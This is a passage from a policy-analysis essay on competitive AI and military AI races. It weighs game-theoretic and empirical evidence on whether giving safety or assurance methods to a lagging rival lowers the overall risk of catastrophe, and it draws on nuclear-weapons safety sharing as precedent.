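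Lifters took more risk as their rank fell from first place to sixth, announcing heavier weights for their next attempt. In sixth place, they attempted at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, which is half the average increase between attempts. Further down the ranking, the extra risk shrank, and in the estimates that Genakos and Pagliero trust most, it had disappeared by about eleventh to fifteenth place. Stafford and colleagues predict a similar pattern, in which the largest gambles come from competitors who are behind but still have a chance.

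However, the gamble is small. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so that chance differs by only about two points between first and sixth place. A failed lift also harms nobody else. Position might affect risk-taking more where winning is worth more, or less where failure would be catastrophic.

The prizes at stake affected how much lifters gambled. From one rank to the next, announced weight rose most between first and second place, by 0.4 kg, and between third and fourth, where lifters drop out of the medals, by just over 0.2 kg. Lifters also responded to rivals behind them. Those with a close rival ahead and a distant one behind attempted 1.2 kg more than those with close rivals on both sides, while those with a distant rival ahead and a close one behind attempted 1.2 kg less. In a race between several AI developers, a company in second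 place might therefore gamble less if the third were close behind, since a failed gamble would cost it its place.

The same lifter was at least 10% more likely to succeed with a given weight when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the pressure of leading is the most likely explanation, since tiredness accounted for little of the difference. A leader who chooses less risk may therefore still fail more often than expected.

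### Giving up instead of gambling

A competitor that falls behind can also stop trying. Economists have studied this with laboratory patent races, in which participants pay for research and the first to reach a target wins a prize. One theory predicted that leaders would invest more than followers. Zizzo tested it in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) and found that leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind. Tied players invested more as they neared the end of the race, but the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect.

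Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a clearer pattern. In each period, players chose no effort, low effort or high effort, which added 0, 1 or 2 points to their knowledge. If both made an effort, each gained an extra point by learning from the other. In equilibrium, a follower who is two or more points behind gives up, so the leader makes only a low effort. When the two are level, both make a high effort.

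Participants behaved broadly as predicted, investing most when tied, less when ahead and least when behind. They also wasted more money in races that began tied than in races that began with a gap. Kassab and Xie found that players invested more after a round in which they had learned from each other.

Both experiments measured effort, and neither gave followers a dangerous shortcut, so they don't directly test whether laggards take more risk. But the results weaken the assumption that a laggard will fight back. They also support the worry that if help brings the laggard level, both sides may spend more on speed, and that knowledge passing between them can encourage them to keep going.

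Some professional investors do take more risk after poor results. Genakos and Pagliero cite earlier research finding that mutual funds doing badly halfway through the year made their portfolios more volatile. Unlike the players in the patent races, fund managers can change how much risk they take without spending more.

### Banks that received too little help

None of these studies tests whether outside help makes a losing competitor more careful. Evidence from bank rescues comes closer, because governments chose how much support to give. In the financial crisis of 2008–2009, some European governments with weak public finances gave troubled banks guarantees instead of enough new capital to make them sound. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Acharya, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) studied what those banks did next, accounting for the fact that governments did not choose at random which banks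 to rescue, or how.

Banks that remained short of capital moved money out of ordinary loans and into risky government debt. They also kept lending to borrowers who would otherwise fail, a practice called zombie lending. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the half-measures left the banking sector riskier and more dependent on emergency funding from the European Central Bank.

Support that kept these banks open without making them sound therefore did not stop them from gambling. This fits the earlier two-option example, where a small improvement to the cautious option leaves a desperate laggard's choice unchanged. However, new capital gives a bank's owners something to lose, whereas an assurance method changes how fast or how safe a competitor can be. The closest equivalent to new capital in a technology race would be making defeat less damaging, which lowers enmity.

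The European result also differs from that of Ben-David and colleagues, who found that distressed American banks were cautious. Stricter supervision may explain part of the difference. Regulators can stop a weak bank from paying dividends or making new loans, but nobody has comparable powers over a state that is losing an arms race.

### Rank and caution among AI developers

Comparing how much safety testing the leading and trailing AI companies publish would not be enough to show that falling behind makes a company take more risk, because a difference could have other causes. A careful company may fall behind because its tests take time, which would make laggards look safer. A rich company may have enough staff both to build the best model and to test it thoroughly, which would make leaders look safer even if being ahead had no effect on how careful they were.

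Publication is also only a rough guide to testing. A company may keep its results private for commercial or security reasons, or publish a long report on tests that did not delay the release. A better measure of caution would be what a company gave up, such as weeks of delay or a drop in performance. That is also closer to what competitors sacrifice for safety in the models.

A single decision is weak evidence of how rank affects risk-taking, even when the company sacrifices something to make it. If a trailing company accepts a weaker product to make it safer, we learn that falling behind does not always lead to gambling, but the company might have been even more careful in first place. Similarly, a leader that slows down may be using the time its lead gives it, or it may have a safety culture that would last even if it lost the lead.

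Genakos and Pagliero could separate these explanations because the lifters they studied changed places often, and partly by luck. AI developers change places less often, and usually because of their own earlier decisions about research, spending and safety. The most informative cases would be sudden changes in rank that a company did not cause, such as those following an unexpectedly strong release by a rival. If the company then shortened tests it had already planned, while similar companies that had not lost ground did not shorten theirs, the evidence that laggards gamble would be much stronger.

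Military programmes are harder still to study because outsiders rarely know which side is ahead, and the states themselves may not know either. Weightlifters can see their ranking, and Fernández Domingos and Han showed their players the exact gap after every round. A government must rely on intelligence estimates, and its choices will depend on where it believes it stands. If two rivals each overestimate the other, both may act like laggards, and help that narrows the gap will not calm either of them unless they notice the change.

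## Why the models disagree: who can cause the disaster and how each side responds

Researchers who agree that laggards gamble can still disagree about whom to help, because their models differ on who can cause a disaster, whether a laggard keeps competing, how much a small lead is worth, and how bad a disaster is compared with losing. Changing just one of these assumptions can reverse the advice.

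### Who can cause the disaster

Making a laggard safer does the most direct good if the laggard's own system could harm everyone, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster and the laggard never wins, so the laggard's precautions matter only through their effect on the leader.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, put these possibilities on one scale. With two competitors, overall safety is

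γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety).

When γ = 1, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues expect γ to be close to 1 if one side suddenly discovers a powerful new algorithm while the other is still building fairly safe systems. If progress is gradual, they expect γ to be closer to 1/2, because the loser will also have a powerful system.

In the published version, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more. This is partly because losers are usually laggards, who take fewer precautions. Each side also has less reason to be careful, since its own precautions are as burdensome as before but now provide only part of the protection.

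Whether helping the laggard is worthwhile can depend on who can cause a disaster. In the earlier example with m = 10, cheaper safety for the laggard made the leader slightly less careful and the laggard more careful. If only the winner can cause a disaster, these changes raise the risk from 50.9% to 52.0%. If each side can cause one independently, the same changes lower the risk from 78.4% to 77.8%. This comparison uses the same choices in both cases, although competitors would probably choose differently if the loser could also cause a disaster.

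In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies that ignore safety procedures develop faster, but only they suffer if something goes wrong. A careless laggard is then no direct danger to anyone else, so an outsider who wants to prevent a shared disaster has little reason to help it.

### When only the most advanced system is dangerous

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable AI can cause a disaster, so making the trailing company safer has no direct effect on the risk.

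In the pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses at a chosen distance above the safety threshold while the laggard keeps developing at full speed. The pause does not remove the danger at once, because the leader's existing system stays in use. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader does not pause, because it would give up growth during a long wait and still be exposed to the danger.

Narrowing the gap can make this leader more careful. In an example with the values used earlier, profits grow at rate 2 with a company's own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, and the threshold rises at half the companies' maximum speed. The disaster rate above the threshold is 0.9, and the discount rate is 3. The leader is exactly at the threshold, and the gap G is the time the laggard needs at full speed to reach the leader's current capability.

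If the leader keeps pace with the threshold, the laggard draws level after a time of 2G, and then both keep pace with it. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas make this worth

0.333 + 0.067 × exp(−6G)

to the leader, as a multiple of its current rate of profit. Racing forever is worth 0.345, whatever the gap.

| Gap (G) | Value of keeping pace | Value of racing forever | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
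| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Keeps pace, with no risk |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Keeps pace, with no risk |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Races until disaster strikes |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Races until disaster strikes |

The leader slows down only when the gap is below about 0.29. Slowing down means giving up its lead, and a larger lead is worth more profit. A leader that is only slightly ahead gives up little and soon has a rival that will also hold back.

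This reverses the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a small lead gives the leader the most reason to cut corners. In their model, teams compete for a single prize, so a leader that slows down too much loses everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies earn profits for as long as they avoid a disaster, and the race has no finish line.

However, a permanent race is also an equilibrium with these values. If a leader waits for a laggard 0.1 behind and both then start racing again, the leader gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately. Closing the gap therefore helps only if the leader expects the laggard to stop once it has caught up. If the disaster rate is above 1, the permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader at the threshold slows down however large its lead.

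Secrecy makes restraint harder. With the same values, two tied companies can hold each other to the threshold only if each sees the other's progress within about 0.61 units of time. If the delay is longer, a company that cheats can build a lead of more than 0.3 before its rival responds, which is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

### Does the laggard keep competing?

A laggard that has given up is usually harmless, and help may bring it back into the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg and three other economists, concludes that a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead. Even a follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's will not compete unless it can jump ahead. A safety method that saves the follower enough time to jump ahead could therefore add a second serious competitor to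 the race.

Once both sides are competing, a narrower gap may make them work harder. In the main model of Harris and Vickers (1987), whose theory Zizzo later tested in the laboratory, the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar result for a two-stage race. If extra effort goes into speed at the expense of safety, these models support helping the leader.

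Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, showed that competition between two firms that innovate repeatedly is not always fiercest when they are closest. In his model, a firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, and also when it is behind and wants to regain the lead. In such a race, bringing the laggard closer could make both sides compete less fiercely.

Laggards sometimes fight back and win. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which started behind the Human Genome Project and, in his account, beat it to a draft of the human genome in 2000. He argues that earlier models could not explain this, because in some a firm's accumulated knowledge has no effect on its strategy, and in others the laggard gives way to the leader.

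A follower that stays in the race may also choose riskier research. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), it is more likely than the leader to take a risky path over a safer one that requires the same effort on average. In *Hail Mary Pass*, a follower that is close to quitting gambles no matter how low the return is, and if the return is moderate, the leader also gambles to pre-empt the follower. Both sides may therefore be dangerous just before the follower gives up, although in these models a side whose gamble fails loses only progress or money.

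Making gambles cheaper can have opposite effects on laggards, depending on how far behind they are. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews models firms that can choose between an ordinary research method and a "crazy" one. Reducing the cost of the crazy method makes the follower work harder when it is far behind but less hard when it is close. In a close race, the lower cost reduces the stakes for both firms, because it makes falling far behind less costly and pulling far ahead less profitable.

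Help that makes a laggard's fast option safer could similarly revive a distant competitor while relieving the pressure on a close one. This is only an analogy, since Andrews models a lower cost of research, not a lower chance of disaster. But it gives another reason to find out how far behind a laggard is before helping it.

### How much is a small lead worth?

In the earlier calculations with the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, helping the laggard lowered the risk at m = 5 and raised it at m = 10, where m measures how decisive a lead is. Solving the same equations for values in between shows that the help starts to raise the risk at about m = 8.4. At that value, the leader in the example would win about 84% of the time if both sides were equally careful and had the same cost of safety.

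This percentage depends on the example's other values, including a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, so an outsider can't use it as a rule for real races. But it shows that the case against helping the laggard can hold even when the slightest lead doesn't guarantee victory.

Emery and colleagues link decisiveness to how AI research progresses. If researchers can build transformative AI by applying more computing power to known methods, a lead in computing power is likely to decide who wins the race. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, the laggard might find the right one first.

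Gan also finds that races are safer when a head start matters less. In his main example, arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Making the contest half as sensitive to arrival time lowers that chance to 49%, while making it twice as sensitive raises it to 81%. Gan's companies start level, so these figures don't show which side to help. They suggest that reducing the advantage of arriving first could lower the risk more than a modest improvement in safety would.

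### How bad is a disaster compared with losing?

Competitors that fear disaster much more than defeat may hold back without any help. Roussel and colleagues describe four situations for two states that can race or pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both would rather pause together, but each races if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

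They give a safe win a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of −C. If the winner gets everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, and C corresponds to an enmity of 1/(1 + C). With the values used earlier, their formulas give these risks of catastrophe:

| Enmity | Leader would win 95% of the time if both paused | Evenly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.39 | Only the laggard races: 2.9% | Both race: 15% |
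| 0.20 to 0.39 | Only the laggard races: 2.9% | Both pause with trust: 0%; otherwise both race: 15% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Both pause: 0% | Both pause with trust: 0%; otherwise both race: 15% |
| Below 0.10 | Both pause: 0% | Both pause: 0% |

Closing the gap lowers the risk only when enmity is between 0.20 and 0.39, and only if the rivals trust each other. When enmity is between 0.10 and 0.20, closing the gap can raise the risk but not lower it, because the leader's large advantage was already enough to make both sides pause.

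Stafford and colleagues instead find that closing the gap helps most when enmity is high, because catching up gives the laggard in their model a safer way to compete that these states lack.

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when luck plays a larger part in the race. The table assumes a race as decisive as m = 10 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. At m = 5, where luck matters more, evenly matched states can agree to pause if enmity is below about 0.57, compared with 0.39 in the table. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert warnings and the creation of AI safety institutes. If they are right, states may be moving towards conditions where a pause is possible.

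Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse disaster does not discourage racing. If a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, holding back offers no protection. The harm from a disaster is the same whether a state deploys first or second, so it does not affect the decision. Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the states in their model can agree to pause before either deploys.

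The cost of disaster matters again in Tan's model when one side believes that its rival is less safe. Fear of the rival's system then becomes a reason to deploy first. If the loser gets none of the prize, a competitor prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than

[I − D × (own safety − rival's safety)] / own safety,

where I is the cost of deployment, D is the cost of a disaster, and safety is the chance of avoiding one.

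Suppose I = 1, D = 5 and the leader's safety is 90%. The next table shows how large the prize must be before each side wants to go first, if each knows how safe the other is.

| Laggard's safety | Leader wants to go first above | Laggard wants to go first above |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 98% | 1.56 | 0.61 |

A leader facing the laggard with 78% safety would deploy even for a prize worth less than half the cost of deployment, just to stop the laggard from deploying first. Raising the laggard's safety to 90% removes this motive. Raising it to 98% makes the leader even more willing to wait, but it gives the laggard a reason to hurry, because the laggard now sees the leader as the dangerous one.

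In this example, the first deployment comes latest when the two sides are equally safe. An early deployment by the 98% laggard would still be less dangerous than one by the leader. Tan's model thus gives an argument for helping the laggard that the other models lack, though it works only if the leader learns of the improvement and believes it.

### Which recipient each assumption favours

The table takes each assumption on its own, although real races combine several of them.

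| Assumption | Recipient it favours |
|---|---|
| Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the leader nearly always wins | Leader |
| Either side can cause a disaster, and the laggard is already taking large risks | Laggard |
| Only the most advanced system is dangerous | Leader, unless a smaller gap would persuade it to slow down |
| The laggard has given up | Leader |
| The laggard is still competing and about to gamble | Laggard, if the help is large enough to change its choice |
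| A small lead usually decides the race | Leader |
| Luck matters a great deal | Both sides |
| Losing is almost as bad as a disaster | Laggard, if the help gives it a safer way to compete |
| A disaster is much worse than losing | Neither, if the safety gain is small and both sides are holding back |
| Each side fears that the other is less safe | Whichever side is less safe |

### How much less careful could the leader become?

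Even if help for the laggard makes the leader less careful, the overall risk may still fall. A calculation with made-up numbers, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much room there is. Suppose that help cuts the laggard's risk of causing a disaster from 22% to 2%, and that the leader's risk starts at 10%. If the two risks are independent, the overall risk before the help is

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.22) = 29.8%.

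If the leader's risk changes to x, the overall risk after the help is 1 − (1 − x) × 0.98. This stays below 29.8% as long as x is below 28.4%, so the leader's risk could almost triple before the help did more harm than good.

Other assumptions about who can cause a disaster leave less room:

| Who can cause a disaster | Overall risk before help | Leader's break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Either side, independently | 29.8% | 28.4% |
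| Either side, with failures that overlap completely | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Only the winner, and the leader wins 70% of the time | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| Only the winner, and the leader wins 90% of the time | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| Only the leader, because its system is the most advanced | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Failures overlap completely if anything that makes the safer system fail also makes the other one fail. That could happen if both sides used similar AI with the same hidden flaw. In the last row, the laggard's safety is irrelevant, so matters get worse whenever the leader becomes less cautious.

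If the help is less effective, the leader's risk also has to stay lower. For example, if help cuts the laggard's risk only to 12% and the risks are independent, the leader's risk has to stay below about 20%.

The models give some idea of how strongly a leader might react to help for the laggard. In the earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, such help raised the leader's own risk by about 7 percentage points at an enmity of 0.5 and by 21 points at 0.3. With luck added, the increase was about 3 points at m = 10 and an enmity of 0.5.

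These leaders started from risks much higher than 10%, so the comparison is rough. If the risks are independent, only the 21-point reaction would exceed the margin of about 18 points. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the leader wins 90% of the time, the margin is smaller, and even the 3-point reaction would exceed it.

Gan's results also suggest that competitors cancel only part of a safety gain by speeding up. In one case, safety research becomes 25% more productive for all three companies, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if they kept the same pace. They speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tests, speeding up cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. But these companies are reacting to becoming safer themselves. A leader that receives no help would be reacting to the threat from its rival, so its response could be stronger or weaker.

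### No model of the exact question

No published paper appears to solve a model of a race in which only the laggard's cost of safety falls. Jensen and colleagues come closest because they help one competitor at a time, but they do it with cheaper computing power, which the recipient can also use to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary every firm's resources. Stafford and colleagues give a safety advance to both sides. Roussel and colleagues use the same level of safety for any state that races, and Fudenberg and Koh use the same threshold for both companies.

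The extensions in earlier sections, which let one side alone be safe with less loss of speed, leave out anything that happens over time. A laggard might use the speed it saves to catch up first and choose its level of safety later, or the leader might respond only after it learns that the laggard is getting help.

A more direct answer may not be hard to get, because Jensen and colleagues' program is public and their equations already let the two terms that govern the cost of safety, A and θ, differ between developers. Researchers could raise A or lower θ for the weaker developer alone, first where either developer can cause a disaster and then where only the winner can, and compare the results. They could then test whether the answer holds in a race with several rounds, an extension that Jensen and colleagues propose.

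## Which rival should receive which assurance methods in military AI

When a government shares assurance methods with a military rival, the choice of method may matter as much as whether the rival is ahead or behind, because some methods mainly speed up the cautious option and others mainly make the fast option safer.

### What each method makes easier

Militaries test a weapon by running it through many trials and counting the failures. If it passes 299 independent trials without a failure, its engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 2,995 trials. A method that replaces some field trials with reliable simulations therefore saves the most time for a military that insists on strong evidence, and none for one that would have skipped the trials. Better testing mainly speeds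 the cautious option, but it also improves performance, because engineers know what to fix once a trial shows when a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. Engineers can prove that a flight controller never issues a command outside set limits, but nobody can specify "recognises civilians" precisely enough for such a proof. Verification therefore suits simple, well-understood systems better than new ones that learn from data, and it too mainly speeds up the cautious option. Verified software is also harder to hack, so a rival that learned the method would get a tougher weapon as well as a safer one. In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used verification to protect an unmanned helicopter against attackers who already had access to part of its computer system.

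A run-time monitor watches a system while it operates. If the system breaks a set limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup or shuts the system down. Engineers can fit one without fully understanding the system, so a monitor mainly makes the fast option safer. It may also add a good deal of military power, since commanders may use a weapon they would otherwise have left in storage.

The earlier two-option example shows how good a monitor has to be. One that prevents between about 30% and 91% of the fast option's disasters tempts the rival with enmity of 0.4 to gamble, which makes the overall risk higher than it would be with no monitor.

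Authorisation locks stop a weapon from arming until someone with the right code allows it. They guard against theft, accidents and officers who act without orders, which matters most when a military spreads its weapons out and keeps them ready to fire. Locks therefore also make the fast option safer, but they add little to performance and can slow a weapon down. They don't stop an autonomous weapon from picking the wrong target after a commander has properly released it. Preventing that would require a person to approve each strike. A quick and reliable link for these approvals would reduce the cautious option's main military drawback, the delay from keeping a person involved.

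Incident reporting changes what happens after a failure. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a case that worries American and Chinese experts, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and one government has minutes to decide whether the other has attacked. A message that the system has malfunctioned could prevent a war. Such messages help more with the fast option because it fails more often, but a government might also send a false one to cover a real attack. Reports on the causes of past accidents instead help engineers on both sides avoid repeating them.

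| Method | What it mainly does | Gain in military performance |
|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation procedures | Speeds the cautious option | Large, if engineers use the results to fix faults |
| Formal verification | Speeds the cautious option | Moderate, mostly through resistance to hacking |
| Run-time monitors | Makes the fast option safer | Large, if commanders then use a weapon they had held back |
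| Authorisation locks | Makes the fast option safer | Small |
| Incident alerts | Limits the harm when either option fails | Very small |

Nobody has measured how militaries respond to these methods, and the details of a method's design and use can change which rival should receive it. A testing procedure designed for swarms would help a rival field a swarm. A monitor fitted to an old, well-understood drone might replace months of trials.

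### Why the sorting matters

The next table gives the risk of disaster in the two-option example for three rivals that differ only in enmity. In the third column, help raises the cautious option's chance of winning from 10% to 20%. In the fourth, help lowers the fast option's risk of disaster from 22% to 12%.

| Rival's enmity (e) | No help | Cautious option made faster | Fast option made safer |
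|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 22% | 12% |

A donor who cannot tell whether e is 0.4 or 0.6 can speed up the cautious option without increasing the risk, as long as the leader does not react. Making the fast option safer lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival would have gambled anyway, but raises it by ten if the rival would otherwise have held back, so it makes sense only if the donor thinks the rival was more likely than not to gamble.

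Suppose the help makes the leader less careful, which adds three percentage points to the overall risk. Speeding up the cautious option is then worthwhile if the chance that e = 0.6 is above 15%. Making the fast option safer is worthwhile only if that chance is above 65%.

The leader also has less to fear from a rival getting help with testing than help with monitors. If testing help makes the cautious option faster, each of these rivals wins 20% of the time. If monitors make the fast option safer, both rivals gamble and each wins 30% of the time. A leader that understood this would have less reason to cut its own safety in response to testing help.

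This advantage disappears if the rival is desperate enough. At e = 0.9, doubling the cautious option's chance of winning changes nothing, and only a safer fast option lowers the risk. A donor confident that it faces such a rival should prefer methods that make the fast option safer, even though these would be the most dangerous to give to anyone else.

### What a donor has to estimate

The donor first needs to know how far behind the rival is in a particular weapon, and especially whether the rival has a version that would work at all. A ranking of the two countries' best AI models would be of little use here, because a military can field a crude autonomous weapon with an old model. Talks about safety may give the donor better evidence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that such talks give Washington valuable insight into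 Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. For example, a request for help with monitoring a swarm suggests that the rival has one. A rival that knows this may ask for less help than it needs, or exaggerate its progress to get more.

It is harder to judge whether the rival would deploy without help. A rival can give speeches about speed without preparing to deploy, so better evidence would be that it has trained units to use the weapon, written orders for it or moved it to a border. A rival that has left a prototype in a laboratory for two years is probably holding back for a reason, and the donor should find out whether that reason is safety. If it is, a monitor could remove the main obstacle to deployment.

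How much a government fears losing depends on the dispute as much as on the government. It may accept defeat over a distant island but regard defeat near its capital as the end of the regime. The donor therefore has to consider which war the weapon is meant for. That can change within weeks, and the donor cannot take back a method it has already shared.

The last estimate, how the leader would react, is easier to make if the leader is the donor, because it partly controls its own reaction. It could fix its testing schedule before sharing anything and refuse to shorten it later, although a new government might not keep to that. A third country giving the help has to guess, and a leader that discovered secret help might assume that the rival had received much more.

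A donor needs to consider these estimates together, because the effect of each depends on the others. For example, high enmity is a reason to help a rival that is about to deploy, but a reason for caution towards one that has no usable weapon.

### A desperate near-rival and a distant one

The rival with e = 0.9 in the table is a state about a year behind its enemy. Its forces are losing ground, and it has already moved a barely tested autonomous drone swarm to the front. A third country that wants to avoid a disaster should offer this state monitors and locks. Cutting the swarm's risk of disaster from 22% to 12% reduces the overall danger even if the leading side becomes a few percentage points less careful.

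Speeding up this rival's cautious option would work better in principle, since it would cut the risk to 2%. But a rival this hostile would switch only if the cautious option won nearly as often as the swarm. That much help is close to military aid, and the leader would probably treat it as such. Engineers also need months to fit and tune a monitor, so an offer made after the swarm reaches the front may come too late.

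Now take an equally hostile state that has not begun to build a swarm. If it built one with what it knows today, the weapon would give it a 1% chance of winning and a 22% chance of causing a disaster. Waiting means certain defeat, worth −0.9, and deploying would be worth

−0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.22 = −0.913.

The state therefore waits and poses no risk of disaster. It would gain from deploying the weapon only if the weapon's risk fell below 9%. A monitor that cut the risk to 5% would lead the state to deploy, raising the risk it poses from zero to 5% and its chance of winning by one percentage point. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the weapon, which would make the state somewhat less willing to deploy.

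The donor should withhold monitors from this rival, but it can still share an incident channel, which gives the rival no new weapon. Some testing methods may even discourage the rival from deploying the weapon it has. If its generals wrongly believe that the swarm carries only a 5% risk, they will want to deploy it, and honest trials showing the true figure of 22% would change their minds. Unlike a monitor or a lock, testing can reveal that a weapon is riskier than its owners think, which is a reason to share testing methods with overconfident militaries in particular.

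The donor could also ask for restraint in return. Stafford and Trager propose a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for shared knowledge, and they find that it can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

The distant rival may draw closer, and once it has a weapon it intends to use, the donor will wish it had supplied the monitor earlier. As a compromise, the donor could develop the monitor in advance and train the rival's engineers on general principles, but hold back the version that fits a particular weapon. The rival would then wait less time for a working monitor when it needed one, and the lack of a monitor would remain an obstacle to deployment until then. This approach depends on the donor noticing in time that the rival has changed its plans.

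### Giving methods to both sides

Sharing a method with both sides reduces the chance that either sees it as aid to an enemy. But publishing a method that the leader already has helps only the laggard, as the earlier extension of *Racing to the Precipice* showed. Developing a method jointly avoids this problem, because neither side has it at the start.

A military that privately receives a lock or monitor from its enemy may never install it, for fear that the device hides a way to disable its weapons. If the design is published instead, the military's engineers can inspect it and build their own. They can also trust a published testing procedure more easily than a secret one, because outsiders will have looked for its faults.

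But a public method reaches every state, including those that have not yet entered the race. This matters little for formal verification, because its main tools are already available to anyone and a government can help more with training than with software. It matters more for a cheap monitor that works on many kinds of swarm. A government could publish how to count trials and measure uncertainty, and offer a monitor privately to a state already using such weapons. It could keep its own test results secret, since an enemy could learn from them which conditions confuse the government's sensors.

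A state may also lead in one application and trail in another. Suppose one country has better software for planning air operations and its rival has better drones. A general method for finding errors in image recognition would help both of the rival's programmes. Because the rival trails in planning and leads in drones, a donor that gave it the method could reduce one danger while increasing the other.

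The donor can limit this by sharing narrow methods. Trials designed for early-warning radar software are hard to use on a drone, whereas a general tool for fixing errors in neural networks works on almost anything. When each side leads in some areas, they can also trade help. A government may find it easier to defend the exchange at home if it gets something useful in return, and each side's gains offset some of the other's. They would still have to agree on where each leads, which militaries have good reasons to hide.

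### What nuclear powers shared and refused

States have faced a version of this decision with nuclear weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a technology's complexity affects whether rivals can share it. Officials can explain the idea of a simple lock in a conversation or a speech. For more complex systems, engineers on both sides need long contact and enough trust to pass on unwritten know-how.

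The simple case was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. His administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection, and that December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American precautions in a public speech. The Americans shared the idea but kept the detailed designs to themselves.

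American help for Russia went much further in the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse. The United States paid for protective blankets and safer rail cars for moving warheads, and for fences and alarms at storage sites. Weapons scientists from the two countries also worked together on securing nuclear material. By then Russia was poor and far less hostile, so this help is weak evidence of what either side would have accepted at the height of the Cold War.

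In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power, safety and security and was eager to learn, while the United States was ahead in all of them. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing permissive action links with China. American and Chinese laboratories did work together on protecting nuclear material, but allegations of Chinese spying ended that work late in the decade.

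Some contact later resumed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. In July 2026 the centre instead hosted talks between experts from both countries.

The United States gave Pakistan money and equipment to help guard its nuclear weapons, but no American locks for them. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that the United States had spent almost $100 million on items such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment. American officials worried that sharing the locks would reveal too much about American weapons, and Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a secret off switch.

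Fences and guards protect weapons in storage, which is the cautious way to keep them. Locks help most when weapons are out with troops and ready to use. In effect, the United States helped Pakistan store its weapons safely but withheld the locks that would have made it safer to keep them ready for use. It withheld them to protect secrets, and there is little sign that anyone considered risk compensation.

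It is much clearer what was shared than whether the sharing changed risk-taking. The Soviet Union eventually built its own locks, but its leaders had always kept tight political control over nuclear weapons and might have built them without American encouragement. Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile for battlefield use in 2011, after years of American help. Commanders would have to move such weapons close to the fighting, where they are harder to control. India's stronger conventional army explains Pakistan's decision better than American security help does, so the decision is weak evidence of risk compensation. It does show that security help alone did not make Pakistan cautious.

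The United States' own behaviour raises a similar doubt. Its stockpile in Europe kept growing after the locks arrived and reached about 7,000 weapons by the late 1960s. The locks may have made such large numbers easier to accept, but the army had planned much of the growth before then. Researchers cannot compare the recipient in any of these cases with a similar state that got no help.

The nuclear record supports the narrower claim that rivals can share the idea behind a safety device without giving away the weapon. A lock is separate from the physics of a bomb, so a state can install one without making the explosion bigger. Sharing safety methods will often be harder in military AI, because finding faults in targeting software is part of improving it.

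### The United States and China in late 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts and China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

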